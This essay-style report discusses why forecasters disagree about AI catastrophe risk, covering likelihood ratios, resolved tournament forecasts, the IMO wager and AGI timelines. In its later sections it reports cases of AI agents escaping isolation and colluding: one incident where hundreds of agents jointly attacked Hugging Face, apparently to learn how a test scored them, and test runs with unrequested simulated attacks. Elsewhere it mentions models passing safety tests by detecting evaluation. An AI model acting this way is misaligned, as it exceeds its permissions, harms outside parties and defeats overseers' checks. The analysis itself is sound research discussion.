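A third person who gave the two readings equal weight would average the chances, getting 40% and 35%. The likelihood ratio would be about 1.14, raising the risk only from 10% to 11%. Someone unsure what an incident means therefore learns very little from it. CSET would prefer methods that show such ignorance by stating separately how far the evidence supports a claim and how far it leaves the claim open. In that spirit, the third person could report a range of 4% to 25%, which is more informative than 11%.

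Before the incident, Ines gave it a 24% chance overall and Omar gave it 47%, so its occurrence slightly favours his view of how AI behaves. If they made many such predictions, they could find out whose readings deserved more trust.

Real forecasters differ at least as much. The 2023 participants split over whether two deadly AI incidents would be a bad sign, and their answers about METR's tests imply very different likelihood ratios for the same finding.

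| Forecaster | Risk now | Risk if the tests find dangerous abilities | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median sceptic | 0.1% | 1% | 10 |
| Blake (sceptic) | 0.20% | 0.22% | 1.1 |
| Xander (concerned) | 35% | 45% | 1.5 |
| Yael (concerned) | 22.9% | 30.5% | 1.5 |

People responded differently to even the best shared crux that anyone found. Xander added ten points because the finding would mean that powerful AI was closer. Zoe, also from the concerned group, would have become a little less worried because it would show that testers were doing their job well. Riley saw both effects and couldn't tell how they would balance out.

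Rosenberg and colleagues found that both the concerned and the sceptics disagreed among themselves about whether a year of explosive economic growth would be a bad sign. Of the sceptics, five would have raised their forecast of catastrophe, two would have lowered it and four wouldn't have changed it. Xander's forecast would have dropped to about 25%, because humanity would by then have survived for a year alongside extremely capable AI. The concerned group found the growth question more informative than any other, but learning the answer should widen the median pair's disagreement by about 5%, almost exactly as much as the METR question should narrow it.

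### Disagreement with unlimited data

*Fragility of asymptotic agreement under Bayesian learning* (Acemoglu, Chernozhukov and Yildiz, 2016) proves that two people who are unsure how to interpret evidence may never agree, however much of it they see. In standard models of learning, people know how often each signal appears if a hypothesis is true, and so end up agreeing. For every such model, the paper shows a way to add a tiny amount of uncertainty about what the signals mean that leaves both people almost certain they will disagree substantially for ever.

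Here is a rough version of their simplest example, with invented numbers and an AI test added. A laboratory repeatedly tests a family of AI systems. Ines initially thinks there is a one-third chance that the systems are dangerous, and Omar thinks there is a two-thirds chance. Ines is 99% sure that the test is right 79% to 81% of the time, while Omar is 99% sure that it is right 74% to 76% of the time. Each gives a 1% chance that the test is meaningless, in which case all proportions of alarms are equally likely.

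After many thousands of tests, 80% have raised the alarm. Ines is now more than 99.9% sure that the systems are dangerous. Omar had expected alarms 75% of the time from dangerous systems and 25% from safe ones. The result fits neither, so he decides that the test is meaningless and keeps his probability of danger at two-thirds. If the alarms had settled at 75%, Omar would have been convinced of the danger and Ines would have stayed at one-third. Whatever the proportion of alarms, they finish about a third apart or more.

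Before the tests began, each was nearly certain that they would learn the truth and the other would not. This is consistent with Blackwell and Dubins, because Ines and Omar end up making identical predictions about how often the alarm will sound, even though they still disagree about whether the systems are dangerous. People arguing about AI could likewise agree on how often a model will pass its safety tests but disagree about whether it passes because it is safe or because it can detect that it is being tested.

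Omar seems stubborn here, since a sensible person would suspect that the test was 80% accurate before deciding that it was useless. Acemoglu and colleagues show that, in a broad class of cases, agreement survives if people think the chance of a surprise falls very quickly with its size, as in a bell curve. It can fail if they think the chance falls more slowly, as in the Pareto distribution, which economists use to describe large fortunes. The researchers also show that if the uncertainty is small enough, people's beliefs will come close together and stay close for a long time before separating. The uncertainty in the AI debate is large to begin with, so this result offers little reassurance there.

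They defend Omar's kind of doubt with the example of inspectors looking for a secret nuclear weapons programme. Radioactive residue at one site is strong evidence, and residue at three sites is close to proof. But if the inspectors find it everywhere in the country, they should start to suspect their instruments. Similarly, if a test found a hidden plot in every AI system, including spam filters, that would be better evidence that the test is faulty than that the systems are plotting.

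An economist who thinks that people's peers have little influence on them is more likely to distrust a study that finds a large influence. The political scientist John Bullock argues that disagreement among partisans is never clear evidence of bias, because even perfect Bayesians can learn without coming to agree. By his argument, disagreement over AI risk isn't clear evidence that either camp is biased, though either may be. Someone who would be reassured both by an incident and by its absence, for example, is making a mistake whatever their prior beliefs.

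### Why Aumann's theorem doesn't apply

Aumann's theorem appears to rule out much of this disagreement. Under the theorem, rational people with the same prior beliefs can't knowingly disagree, because another person's opinion is also evidence. The economists John Geanakoplos and Heraklis Polemarchakis showed in 1982 how such people can reach agreement just by repeatedly telling each other their forecasts.

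Someone draws one of nine numbered balls, and Ines and Omar each estimate the chance that it is a 3 or a 4. Both know that Ines will hear whether the number is in 1–3, 4–6 or 7–9, and that Omar will hear whether it is in 1–4, in 5–8 or is 9. The ball is number 1. Ines says the chance is a third and Omar says it is a half. After hearing his answer, Ines still says a third. Omar can now rule out the 4, because if Ines had heard "4–6", she would have worked out from his answer that the ball was the 4 and changed her estimate. That leaves him with 1, 2 and 3, so he also says a third, although neither has told the other what they heard.

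This works because both began with the same beliefs about the balls and knew exactly how the other would reason. The 2023 participants had no such common starting point. Economists often assume common priors because people who have seen the same history should have learned the same things from it. The result of Acemoglu and colleagues weakens that justification. They also cite the economist Faruk Gul, who doubts that assuming common priors makes sense when there was never a time before anyone had any information.

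Hanson has argued that people should be less comfortable with having different priors and should ask where their own came from. If you would have started with the other camp's view had you made different friends, it is hard to explain why your own view deserves more trust. Both 2023 groups face this problem. Most of the concerned came from one social network, and most of the sceptics had built their reputations on short-range questions, where it is often safe to predict little change. A sceptic at 0.12% who gave the concerned group's 20% a 5% chance of being the better forecast would move to about 1.1%.

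The participants came closer to common knowledge of each other's opinions than most opponents do, because they posted their forecasts and reasons on a shared platform. But the theorem requires them to know each other's honest probabilities, to know that the others know them, and so on indefinitely. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* points out that whatever makes it hard for people to share their data can also make it hard to reach this common knowledge. Many participants hardly knew their own probabilities, judging by how much their answers changed between rounds.

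Rosenberg and colleagues also report that the two groups largely didn't trust each other's analyses. Omar could learn from Ines's "a third" only because he knew how she had arrived at it. But a sceptic who thinks the concerned group reasons badly will take its 20% as evidence about the group and learn very little from it about AI.

### Is it a deep disagreement?

The philosopher Robert Fogelin argued in *The Logic of Deep Disagreements* (1985) that argument cannot settle some disputes. Ordinary arguments depend on shared beliefs and shared ways of checking claims. Two engineers who disagree about whether a bridge will carry a lorry still agree on what a load test is for. In a *deep disagreement*, people lack that shared background, so the reasons one side offers don't count as reasons for the other. Fogelin's examples included abortion, where people can agree on all the biology and still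 disagree about the moral status of a fetus. Both sides may be well informed, consistent and fair-minded. He thought they could then only try to persuade each other by means other than argument.

Most of the dispute over AI doesn't fit this description. The two groups in 2023 accepted the same definition of catastrophe and the same rules for scoring forecasts, and both could name evidence that would change their minds. In follow-up interviews, two sceptics said they would revise their views on AI progress if AI could learn from sensory data much as humans do. A few strong findings could close even a 208-fold gap, whereas no discovery in biology seems likely to settle the argument about abortion.

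Both sides also argue from past cases and from causes. The concerned group used past cases when it extended trends in computing power and cited the extinction of large mammals. Sceptics often reasoned from causes. Ash, for example, doubted that AI could wipe out humanity without enormous progress in robotics, having seen how hard it is to keep machines running. Quentin, from the concerned group, thought the sceptics' most helpful point was how long it might take to work AI into the economy, which suggests that the two sides share some standards for judging arguments.

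The question of whom to trust is much closer to Fogelin's idea. Sceptics tend to trust people with a record of accurate forecasts, and the concerned tend to trust people who have thought hard about alignment. Each standard favours the side that holds it, and each is difficult to defend without relying on that same standard. A superforecaster who objects that careful theorists have often been wrong is appealing to track records. An alignment researcher might say that a record on elections and wars is irrelevant to a new kind of mind, but this argument relies on theory.

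Several of the concerned participants had strong public records on short-range forecasts, so they met the sceptics' own standard and still thought the risk was high. A sceptic who trusts track records should give their forecasts some weight, or explain why a good record counts for less when the forecaster is worried about AI.

The participants said how they would react to results from METR's tests, which gives another way to check how deep the disagreement goes. If testers reported dangerous abilities and most sceptics kept their views because they had found a new fault in the tests, the disagreement would look deeper than their answers suggested.

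## What resolved forecasts and recent events have changed

By the middle of 2025, 38 of the 2022 tournament's 172 questions had been resolved. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reported the scores that September. AI did better than most participants had expected on three tests of language models and at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and the superforecasters were further off than the experts.

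| What AI achieved | Superforecasters' probability | Experts' probability | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% | 2.3 |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% | 3.5 |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% | 2.2 |
| Gold-level result at the Olympiad | 2.3% | 8.6% | 3.7 |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% | |

The numbers in the last column can be used as likelihood ratios for deciding whom to trust about AI. The four ratios multiply to about 65, which would be very strong evidence for the experts if the questions were independent. But the same few years of progress in language models raised all four scores, so it is safer to treat them as one surprise with a ratio of about 3. Someone who had trusted superforecasters twice as much as experts on AI should now trust the experts slightly more than the superforecasters.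 Still, the experts showed little foresight, since they had given the Olympiad result less than one chance in eleven.

The experts did worse than the superforecasters on green technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, when the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that take carbon dioxide out of the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, when the median superforecaster had expected 0.32 million and the median expert 0.60 million. The superforecasters had expected less change than the experts in both green technology and AI, which made their forecasts more accurate on green technology and less accurate on AI. Each group seems to have taken the same attitude to change in both fields, although AI turned out to move much faster than green technology.

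Overall accuracy was about equal across the groups in the tournament, with the best and worst only 0.18 standard deviations apart, a difference that chance could easily produce. Superforecasters and experts both did far better than a sample of the educated public, but individuals failed to beat two simple rules, one that predicted no change and one that extended the current trend. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation. That was perhaps enough to beat the no-change rule, but it didn't beat the trend rule.

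The simple rules did well partly because many questions were about rare events that didn't happen, or about quantities that move slowly. Their success is therefore little help in judging the risk of catastrophe. A no-change rule gives human extinction a probability of zero every year, and would have a perfect score until extinction happened.

### Accuracy and beliefs about 2100

The Forecasting Research Institute also compared each participant's accuracy with their forecasts of long-run risks. The correlations were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. The most accurate quarter of participants were not clearly more or less worried about 2100 than the least accurate quarter.

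Sceptics now have a weaker case for trusting superforecasters over experts on AI risk than they had in 2022. Superforecasters had put the chance of AI causing extinction far lower than experts had, and it was reasonable to side with them because of their better records. But they did no better than the experts on the questions that have resolved. The scores don't favour the concerned side either. AI progressed faster than people expected, but the best forecasters in the tournament were not the ones who feared it most.

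Forecasting skill may still be useful for long-run questions, because the researchers could easily have missed a real link between skill and risk estimates. Nearly everyone in the tournament was fairly good at forecasting, and a correlation is harder to detect when skill varies so little. A score based on 38 questions also contains a lot of luck, which shrinks correlations. Suppose skill accounts for only a quarter of the variation in the scores, and the true correlation between skill and lower risk estimates is 0.3. The measured correlation would then be about 0.15, which chance alone can produce among 169 people.

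The scores also mix AI with bioweapons, nuclear weapons and energy. A correct forecast of the price of hydrogen is little evidence of good judgement about AI. Scoring the AI questions alone would be more relevant, but there are few of them, and the high scores would mostly go to people who had expected fast progress. Plenty of people who build AI expect both very fast progress and a good outcome, so those scores would be weak evidence about who is right on risk.

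A larger test comes in 2030, when the next set of questions resolves. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts in the field 9%. A yes would favour the experts by 9 to 1, but a no would favour the superforecasters by only about 1.09 to 1. People who give low probabilities to dramatic events therefore gain a little credit each time nothing happens and can lose a lot from a single event.

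### The Olympiad wager

The Olympiad result also decided a bet between Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano, who both worry about AI. Christiano, an alignment researcher, expected a smoother path to powerful AI, and during an argument in November 2021 they looked for a prediction on which they disagreed. Christiano's *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* (2022) records their forecasts. Christiano gave an 8% chance that an AI built before the contest would win gold in some year from 2022 to 2025, and a 4% chance that one would solve the hardest problem. Yudkowsky gave at least 16% for gold and no figure for the hardest problem.

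Yudkowsky and Christiano bet credibility on whether an AI would win gold. Yudkowsky had given this a 16% probability and Christiano 8%, so if an AI won, Yudkowsky would gain one "bit", meaning that an observer who had trusted the two men equally should now trust him twice as much as Christiano. If no AI won, Christiano would gain only about an eighth of a bit, because the 92% probability he gave that outcome was not much higher than Yudkowsky's 84%.

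Christiano also wrote down in advance how a gold medal would change his views, which few people in this debate have done so precisely. He would raise his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to about 40%, and his probability of an abrupt or "hard" takeoff from 30% to 50%. These changes correspond to likelihood ratios of 2 and 2.3.

He also said the wager had little bearing on whether progress is smooth in crowded fields, because few people had worked on getting computers to prove theorems. He called it a "brute test of a particular intuition" about a field he had never worked in. He and Yudkowsky had looked for questions closer to their real dispute but couldn't find one on which they disagreed.

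In a comment below the post, Yudkowsky listed events he thought more likely on Christiano's view than on his own, such as the world economy doubling within four years before the world ends. Christiano was happy to bet on fast growth, but noted that Yudkowsky could collect only when the end of the world looked close. He didn't expect softer versions of such bets to refute anybody, and wrote that worldviews mostly get "modestly undermined".

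In July 2025 systems from Google and OpenAI each solved the first five problems and scored 35 points out of 42, exactly the threshold for gold. The Olympiad's own graders marked Google's answers, while OpenAI hired three former medallists to mark its own. According to a comment under Christiano's post, the prediction market on the wager then resolved to yes "with Paul confirming". Christiano had promised before the contest to concede if a company made a credible announcement, in terms preserved in *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*. He also wrote there that public progress in mathematics over four years had been near the 90th percentile of his expectations.

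Part of his case still stands. Neither system solved the sixth and hardest problem, and Zvi Mowshowitz's *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold* (2025) calls the outcome less than clear-cut for that reason. The systems were also lucky that so many of the problems were relatively easy. Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025) uses difficulty ratings by Evan Chen, who coaches the American team. Chen rated the five solved problems between 5 and 25 and the sixth at 50, which he calls "brutal". Only one other contest since 2000 had so many problems rated 25 or below. A Google system had already solved a problem rated 30 that spring, and another had solved one rated 40 the year before.

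Epoch AI concludes that the medals mainly showed reliability, since each system had a single attempt at each problem and left no gaps in its proofs. Christiano had estimated beforehand that a system able to do only the more mechanical kinds of problem would win gold in 10% to 20% of years, depending on which problems came up. Yudkowsky therefore gained his bit partly because the exam was easy.

Mowshowitz was more impressed by how the companies had done it. Christiano had mainly worried about losing to a specialised theorem prover, but both winners were general language models working in ordinary prose. Later evidence supports Mowshowitz on this point. At the time, the mathematician Kevin Buzzard said it was unclear whether such systems would ever help with research. In *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* (October 2026), OpenAI released 722 manuscripts written by an unreleased model. Many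 have proofs that a computer can check, but OpenAI warned that the others could contain errors.

One reader thought that doubling an observer's trust in Yudkowsky was far too much for a question neither he nor Christiano had studied carefully, and suggested raising it by about 5%. Christiano largely agreed and moved his own figure to a footnote. The size of the increase matters if anyone hopes to settle larger disputes by accumulating bets. In 2023, the two groups' final odds differed by a factor of 208. Shifting an observer's trust by that much would take about eight independent wins by the same side if each win doubled it, or about 110 if each raised it by 5%. The observer would also have to believe that a good record on such questions predicts accuracy about catastrophe.

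Forecasts of the date had been moving towards Yudkowsky's position for years. *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold* quotes figures in which the median predicted date for an Olympiad gold was 2043 in July 2021, 2029 a year later, 2028 the year after that and 2026 in July 2024. A sensible forecaster may revise repeatedly in one direction, because real surprises can all point the same way, but a forecaster who expects another revision should make it immediately.

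Several people found that the result matched their expectations. Mikhail Samin, who had bet in 2023 that an AI gold by 2027 was more than 70% likely, complained that prediction markets had put the odds much too low. Greg Burnham was pleased with his predictions because the hard problem had gone unsolved, but admitted he hadn't expected language models to improve at proofs so soon. But Alexander Wei, who announced OpenAI's result, recalled that in 2021 he had predicted AI would score only 30% on the much easier MATH test by July 2025, and had thought everyone else was too optimistic.

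After the bet ended, another reader of the original post wrote that they had lost track of which theories had produced the disagreement.

### Closer on dates

Experts and superforecasters now largely agree about when AGI will arrive. In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters gave a 20.5% chance that Bostrom would affirm by 2050 that AGI had arrived, and experts gave 45.5%. The Forecasting Research Institute has since set up a standing panel, a three-year survey of AI experts, superforecasters and the public described in *Introducing LEAP*. In June 2026 the Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reported that both groups gave AGI about an 80% chance of arriving before 2100. If it arrives by then, the median expert expects it in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047.

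These dates assume that AGI arrives this century, so they make it sound nearer than the panel thinks it is. If there is an 80% chance that AGI arrives at all, and half of that chance falls by 2050, the chance of AGI by 2050 is 40%. Experts put a quarter of their conditional probability before 2039 and three-quarters before 2065, so their overall probability of AGI probably passes 50% in the late 2050s.

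Even so, the superforecasters have roughly doubled their figure for 2050, while the experts' has hardly moved. The comparison is rough because the panel has different members and uses a stricter definition of AGI. Under that definition, AGI must outperform very good professionals on nearly all the non-physical work in every mainly non-physical occupation, and cost no more than five times as much as a person.

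The panel is also forecasting a majority verdict by its own members that AGI exists, which can differ from forecasting the arrival of AGI. The Forecasting Research Institute revised an earlier report after readers, including the blogger titotal, pointed out that it had confused the two kinds of forecast.

Agreement among experts doesn't make their dates reliable. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* reviews the views of five expert groups and finds that all have shortened their estimates in recent years and that none seems especially trustworthy. In the 2026 survey, experts also predicted that by 2030 AI would complete, with 80% success, tasks that take a person eight hours. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI systems, reported in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026) that the length of task AI can complete at that success rate was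 doubling about every four months. At that pace, a system would go from one-hour to eight-hour tasks in a year, so the experts' date of 2030 may be too late.

Agreement about dates is poor evidence of agreement about danger. The two camps of 2023 agreed that AI would probably outperform people at nearly all economically relevant work by 2100, but there was still a gap between their risk estimates. A three-year difference between median dates therefore doesn't necessarily mean that the gap has closed since.

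The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* describes a more direct question, which asked experts, superforecasters and the public for the chance of a catastrophe that kills more than 10% of the world's population, both from any cause and as a direct result of AI. The answers are useful for seeing where each group stands, but they are a poor measure of convergence since 2023. The threshold is far lower than an existential catastrophe, and the sceptics in 2023 were much more willing to imagine serious harm from AI than the end of humanity. Two groups could come to agree on the chance of a 10% death toll and still disagree widely about extinction.

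People already working on the problem don't appear to have become less worried. In February 2026, 59 people attending a summit on existential risk gave a median 25% chance of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100. They also expected AGI much sooner than the panel did, with a median date of 2033. The extinction or disempowerment question covers a broader outcome than the 2023 study did, so the 25% isn't strictly comparable with the concerned group's final 20%. But it makes it hard to believe that the gap has closed because concerned people have lowered their estimates.

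### The autonomy question after July 2026

The strongest crux of 2023 was whether testers such as METR will find by the end of 2030 that leading AI systems can replicate, acquire resources and evade deactivation. That question is still open. Nothing published by early October 2026 appears to meet all of those conditions, but testers have come closer than the median sceptic's 1% forecast would have suggested.

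The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) said that two leading models succeeded more than 60% of the time on its tests of skills needed for self-replication. The Institute thought a real attempt at self-replication would probably still fail. Developers have released much more capable systems since then. *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (The Next Web, September 2026) describes the Institute's tests of an early version of OpenAI's latest model with some safeguards switched off. The model completed an unrequested attack on simulated targets outside its task in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for OpenAI's previous model.

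The Hugging Face incident happened outside a simulation. METR investigated it in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026). About 1,200 of OpenAI's agents, which were supposed to be isolated from one another, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack. This is strong evidence that AI agents can leave a test environment and cooperate without permission. It doesn't show that they can copy themselves, cover their own costs and survive a determined attempt to shut them down.

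Suppose these events persuade the median sceptic of 2023 that a yes by 2030 is 50% likely instead of 1%. That sceptic would have put the risk of catastrophe at 1% after a yes and about 0.09% after a no, so their overall estimate rises from 0.1% to about 0.55%. If the median concerned participant also moves to 50%, from 25%, their estimate rises from about 23.4% to 23.9%. The concerned participant's estimate is then about 44 times the sceptic's, down from more than 200 times, but the gap is still about 23 percentage points. This assumes that the incidents are evidence only about how the question will resolve, and people may learn other things from them.

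Both camps can find support in the details. Hugging Face disclosed the attack three days after it ended, which is roughly what the sceptic James had in mind when he compared people to an immune system. But according to the *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026), OpenAI did not find that its own agents were probably responsible until 20 July, a week after the attack ended and after Hugging Face had gone public. A company that takes a week to recognise its own agents may not be ready for agents that try to hide.

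METR thought the agents had attacked mainly to understand how the test would score them. A sceptic could compare this to Narayanan and Kapoor's robot that steals paperclips, which pursues an ordinary task by bad means and gets caught early. Those concerned about AI risk would answer that instrumental convergence predicts this behaviour, since access and allies help with almost any task, including a test. Their reading seems to fit better, because the paperclip robot is one machine whose owner can see what it is doing, while here hundreds of agents joined in before anyone at OpenAI understood what was happening.

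### Who changed their mind

The most visible change came in September, when Dario Amodei called for the industry to pace itself. He had warned about catastrophic risk for years, so what changed was his recommendation. Elon Musk, who has also long worried about AI, posted "Dario is right". Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned that month and warned that AI could kill all humans, NDTV reported. None of the three started out as a sceptic of AI risk.

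Well-known sceptics largely restated their positions. LeCun still called large language models "not a viable path" to human-level intelligence, according to *For Yann Le Cun, LLMs will not lead to human intelligence* (Alliancy, September 2026). Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and persistent critic of these models, disputed that OpenAI's Astra was AGI, according to *AGI has arrived* (Expansión, September 2026). The writer Ramez Naam argued in *Where's the 'intelligence explosion'?* (September 2026) that OpenAI's models had barely improved on the company's real research tasks.

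All three may be right, but that is little comfort about the July incident. Their claims concern general intelligence and how fast AI can improve itself, and the agents that broke into Hugging Face needed neither human-level intelligence nor the ability to build a better successor. LeCun and Marcus can therefore keep their views without explaining the incident away. The incident is harder to reconcile with optimism that rested on companies keeping control of their own systems.

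The eleven sceptics of 2023 would be the most informative people to ask, because they said in advance what would change their minds. Rosenberg and colleagues quote them only under aliases, such as Blake and James, so outsiders can't look up what they think now. The Forecasting Research Institute knows who they are and could ask them the same questions again.

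## Whether decisive evidence can arrive before transformative AI

In July 2025 CSET, the Georgetown research centre, held a closed workshop on AI systems that do AI research. The guests included Thomas Larsen, co-author of *AI 2027*, and Sayash Kapoor, co-author of *AI as Normal Technology*. Over two days they looked for a strong disagreement about the near future and were surprised to find none.

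That November, Asterisk published *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, in which the two teams of authors set out what they agreed on. Nicholas Carlini, an Anthropic researcher who had also been at the workshop, wrote the first draft. The two teams still disagree enormously about the longer run. The *AI 2027* side expects *strong AGI*, which the essay defines roughly as AI that can do virtually everything people can do, just as well but faster and more cheaply. Three of its authors gave median dates of 2030, 2033 and 2035. Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to outperform the best AI in many jobs for at least the next 50 years.

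### Forecasts that both sides share

| Shared forecast | Record by December 2026 |
|---|---|
| AI may beat human experts on most existing benchmarks by 2027 or 2028 | On course |
| In 2029 AI may still fail at simple tasks, such as booking a flight | Open |
| Before strong AGI, AI will mostly be a tool that can't work alone for long periods | Doubtful |
| AI will not independently discover new science by early 2029 | Doubtful |
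| Strong AGI probably won't arrive before 2029 | Open |
| AI will matter at least as much as the internet | Too early to judge |

The benchmark forecast looks likely to prove right. When ARC-AGI-3, a set of interactive puzzles that people can solve completely, came out in March 2026, every leading model scored below 1%. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (September 2026), from the ARC Prize Foundation, reports that the model scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard setup and 99.9% with one that used features designed by OpenAI. Both sides thought such scores were possible, but they disagree about how much the scores mean. Narayanan and Kapoor consider benchmarks a poor guide to real work. In *Open-world evaluations for measuring frontier AI capabilities*, Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues report that software maintainers would reject most of the solutions that pass SWE-bench, a popular coding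 test.

The forecast that AI can't work alone for long has held up less well. Kapoor and colleagues describe how hundreds of AI agents at the software company Cursor worked nonstop for a week in January 2026 and wrote a web browser with more than a million lines of code. It could display simple websites but was far from ready for ordinary users.

The forecast about science faces a harder test. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are spread out, which he had found with the company's Claude model. According to International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the organisations behind the proof-checking language Lean and its main library certified the proof a day later, though no human yet fully understands it. In Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician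 claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis*, Alpöge says he began with a 1969 proof of a similar statement in a simpler branch of mathematics and found a substitute for a technique that doesn't carry over. He says Claude worked out crucial later steps and, near the end, "far outpaced me".

Alpöge chose the approach, so Claude didn't make the discovery independently, and some people would say that mathematics isn't science. Both sides can therefore maintain that their forecast holds, but only by interpreting it narrowly.

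Even a perfect record for the shared forecasts would do little to settle the dispute. If two views give an event the same probability, its likelihood ratio is 1, so the event can't favour either view. Some of the forecasts are even weaker tests, because the authors claim only that something is possible or wouldn't surprise them. For example, a forecast that AI might book flights reliably in 2029 is consistent with either outcome.

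But two sides can agree that an outcome is unlikely and still give it very different probabilities. The *AI 2027* authors agreed "only barely" that strong AGI probably won't arrive before 2029. As an invented example, suppose they gave it a 40% chance of arriving by then and Narayanan and Kapoor gave it 2%. Its arrival would favour the *AI 2027* side by 20 to 1, and its absence would favour the other side by 98 to 60. If it didn't arrive, an observer who had trusted both sides equally would put about 62% on the normal-technology view. Years without strong AGI are therefore weak evidence for that view, and the two sides could work out how weak by publishing their probabilities.

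### Four patterns with the same beginning

*When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026), CSET's own account of the workshop, describes four ways the automation of AI research could unfold.

| Pattern | What happens as AI does more of the research |
|---|---|
| Explosion | Each improvement speeds up the next, until people contribute almost nothing |
| Fizzle | AI does more of the work, but further improvements become too hard to find and progress levels off |
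| Bottleneck | AI speeds up some tasks, and the tasks it can't do limit the overall pace |
| Expanding pie | Progress may be fast but keeps requiring new kinds of human work |

These patterns can look alike for years. In the explosion, AI might at first raise researchers' productivity by 20%, then tenfold, then a thousandfold. The bottleneck pattern follows Amdahl's law, a rule from computer science. If AI makes a fraction f of the work instantaneous and leaves the rest alone, then

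overall speed = 1 / (1 − f)

This formula gives a 20% gain when f is one-sixth, so someone who measured a 20% gain couldn't tell the beginning of an explosion from an ordinary bottleneck. The formula also shows why Narayanan is calm about AI that writes code. In a talk printed in AI as Normal Technology's *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), he guesses that coding and debugging were only about a third of a software engineer's job. If AI made that third instantaneous and nothing else changed, engineers would work 1.5 times as fast, and further improvements in coding couldn't make them any faster.

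Toner and colleagues found that people on each side could explain away evidence against them. Someone who expects slow progress might point out that the best models struggle to use a mouse and keyboard. Someone who expects fast progress can answer that the models only lack good software for it and will soon catch up. If the second person then points to the growing share of research tasks that AI can do, the first can answer that AI is doing the tasks that are easiest to specify and check, and is about to run out of them. Both answers are reasonable, and when nobody has hit a major bottleneck, there may be none or it may lie further ahead.

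The most informative data may also come last. Toner and colleagues arranged AI research as a ladder that rises from engineering to running experiments, having ideas, and choosing the direction of a whole programme. They knew of no benchmarks for the top two rungs, and warned that signs of progress there might not appear until shortly before full automation. They suggested measuring how long AI takes to climb from one rung to the next. That would help, but an estimate for the fourth rung would rest on only two or three earlier intervals.

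### When the answers are due

Most of the 2023 cruxes are due to resolve by the end of 2030. OpenAI wants to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028, two years and nine months earlier. Clark (2026) wrote in *Import AI 458* in May that AI able to develop its own successor could arrive within two years, possibly sooner. As a co-founder of Anthropic, Jack Clark has a good view of the research and a stake in people believing that it is going well. By contrast, the median expert in the Forecasting Research Institute's survey expects AGI in 2050 if it arrives this century, and Narayanan expects AI's transformative effects to unfold "over decades".

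If Clark is right, the answers may arrive after AI has begun to direct its own development, but if the survey's median is right, people will have about twenty years to study them. Two people could agree on which evidence matters and still disagree about whether to wait for it. Suppose a government will adopt an expensive safeguard only once it has the 2030 answers. Someone who sees a 60% chance that AI will be beyond control by then expects that the safeguard will probably come too late. Someone who puts that chance at 1% may see waiting as a small risk that could save a lot of money.

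Alarming answers can also arrive sooner than reassuring ones. If METR or another tester found dangerous abilities tomorrow, the question about them would resolve to yes at once, whereas it can't resolve to no until the deadline. Each year without such a finding can reassure worried people slightly, but a question that stays open until the end of 2030 can't give them a final reassuring answer before 2028. Shorter deadlines would bring answers sooner, but six months without a finding would reassure people much less than seven years without one.

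Some people think even 2028 is too far off. Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* reported in November 2026 that Geoffrey Hinton had given Congress "maybe a year" to act. Meta's chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, wrote that what people do over the next year will have great consequences. Hinton has been wrong about timing before, when he expected AI to outperform radiologists by 2021. But a forecaster who gives his warning even a 10% chance of being right has some reason not to base policy on questions that resolve in four years.

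The two sides can't easily settle the timing before turning to the danger. They also disagree about how soon AI will automate research, and the four patterns give little help with that question until the patterns diverge from one another.

### Smoke without an alarm

Yudkowsky doubts that the evidence will be clear enough in time. In *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017), he describes an experiment by the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley, who let smoke into a room where students were filling in questionnaires. Of the students who were alone, 75% reported the smoke, compared with 10% of those sitting with two actors who ignored it. People look at each other to decide whether there is an emergency. Yudkowsky argues that a fire alarm is useful mainly because everyone hears it, so nobody feels foolish for leaving.

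He expects warning signs from AI but no equivalent of a fire alarm, because every sign will be open to argument. He also doesn't think the public can count on experts to see the breakthrough coming. Wilbur Wright said in 1901 that powered flight was fifty years away, but he and his brother flew in 1903. Enrico Fermi thought in 1939 that a chain reaction in uranium was probably impossible, then built the first reactor three years later. These examples are hand-picked, and many experts have expected breakthroughs that never came. Still, the examples show that a lack of agreement among experts is poor evidence that something is far away.

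The usual reply is that AI won't go from harmless to overwhelming in one step. If its abilities grow gradually, weaker systems should show weaker forms of the dangerous behaviour while people can still correct it. Katja Grace, who studies AI forecasting, argued in *Beyond fire alarms* (2021) that people often act on large dangers without anything like an alarm. This is a fair answer to the claim that nobody will move first. But gradual progress can still be fast. *AI 2027* also forecasts continuous progress, but it forecasts a dramatic speed-up once AI automates AI research, which could leave very little time between a useful sign and a disaster.

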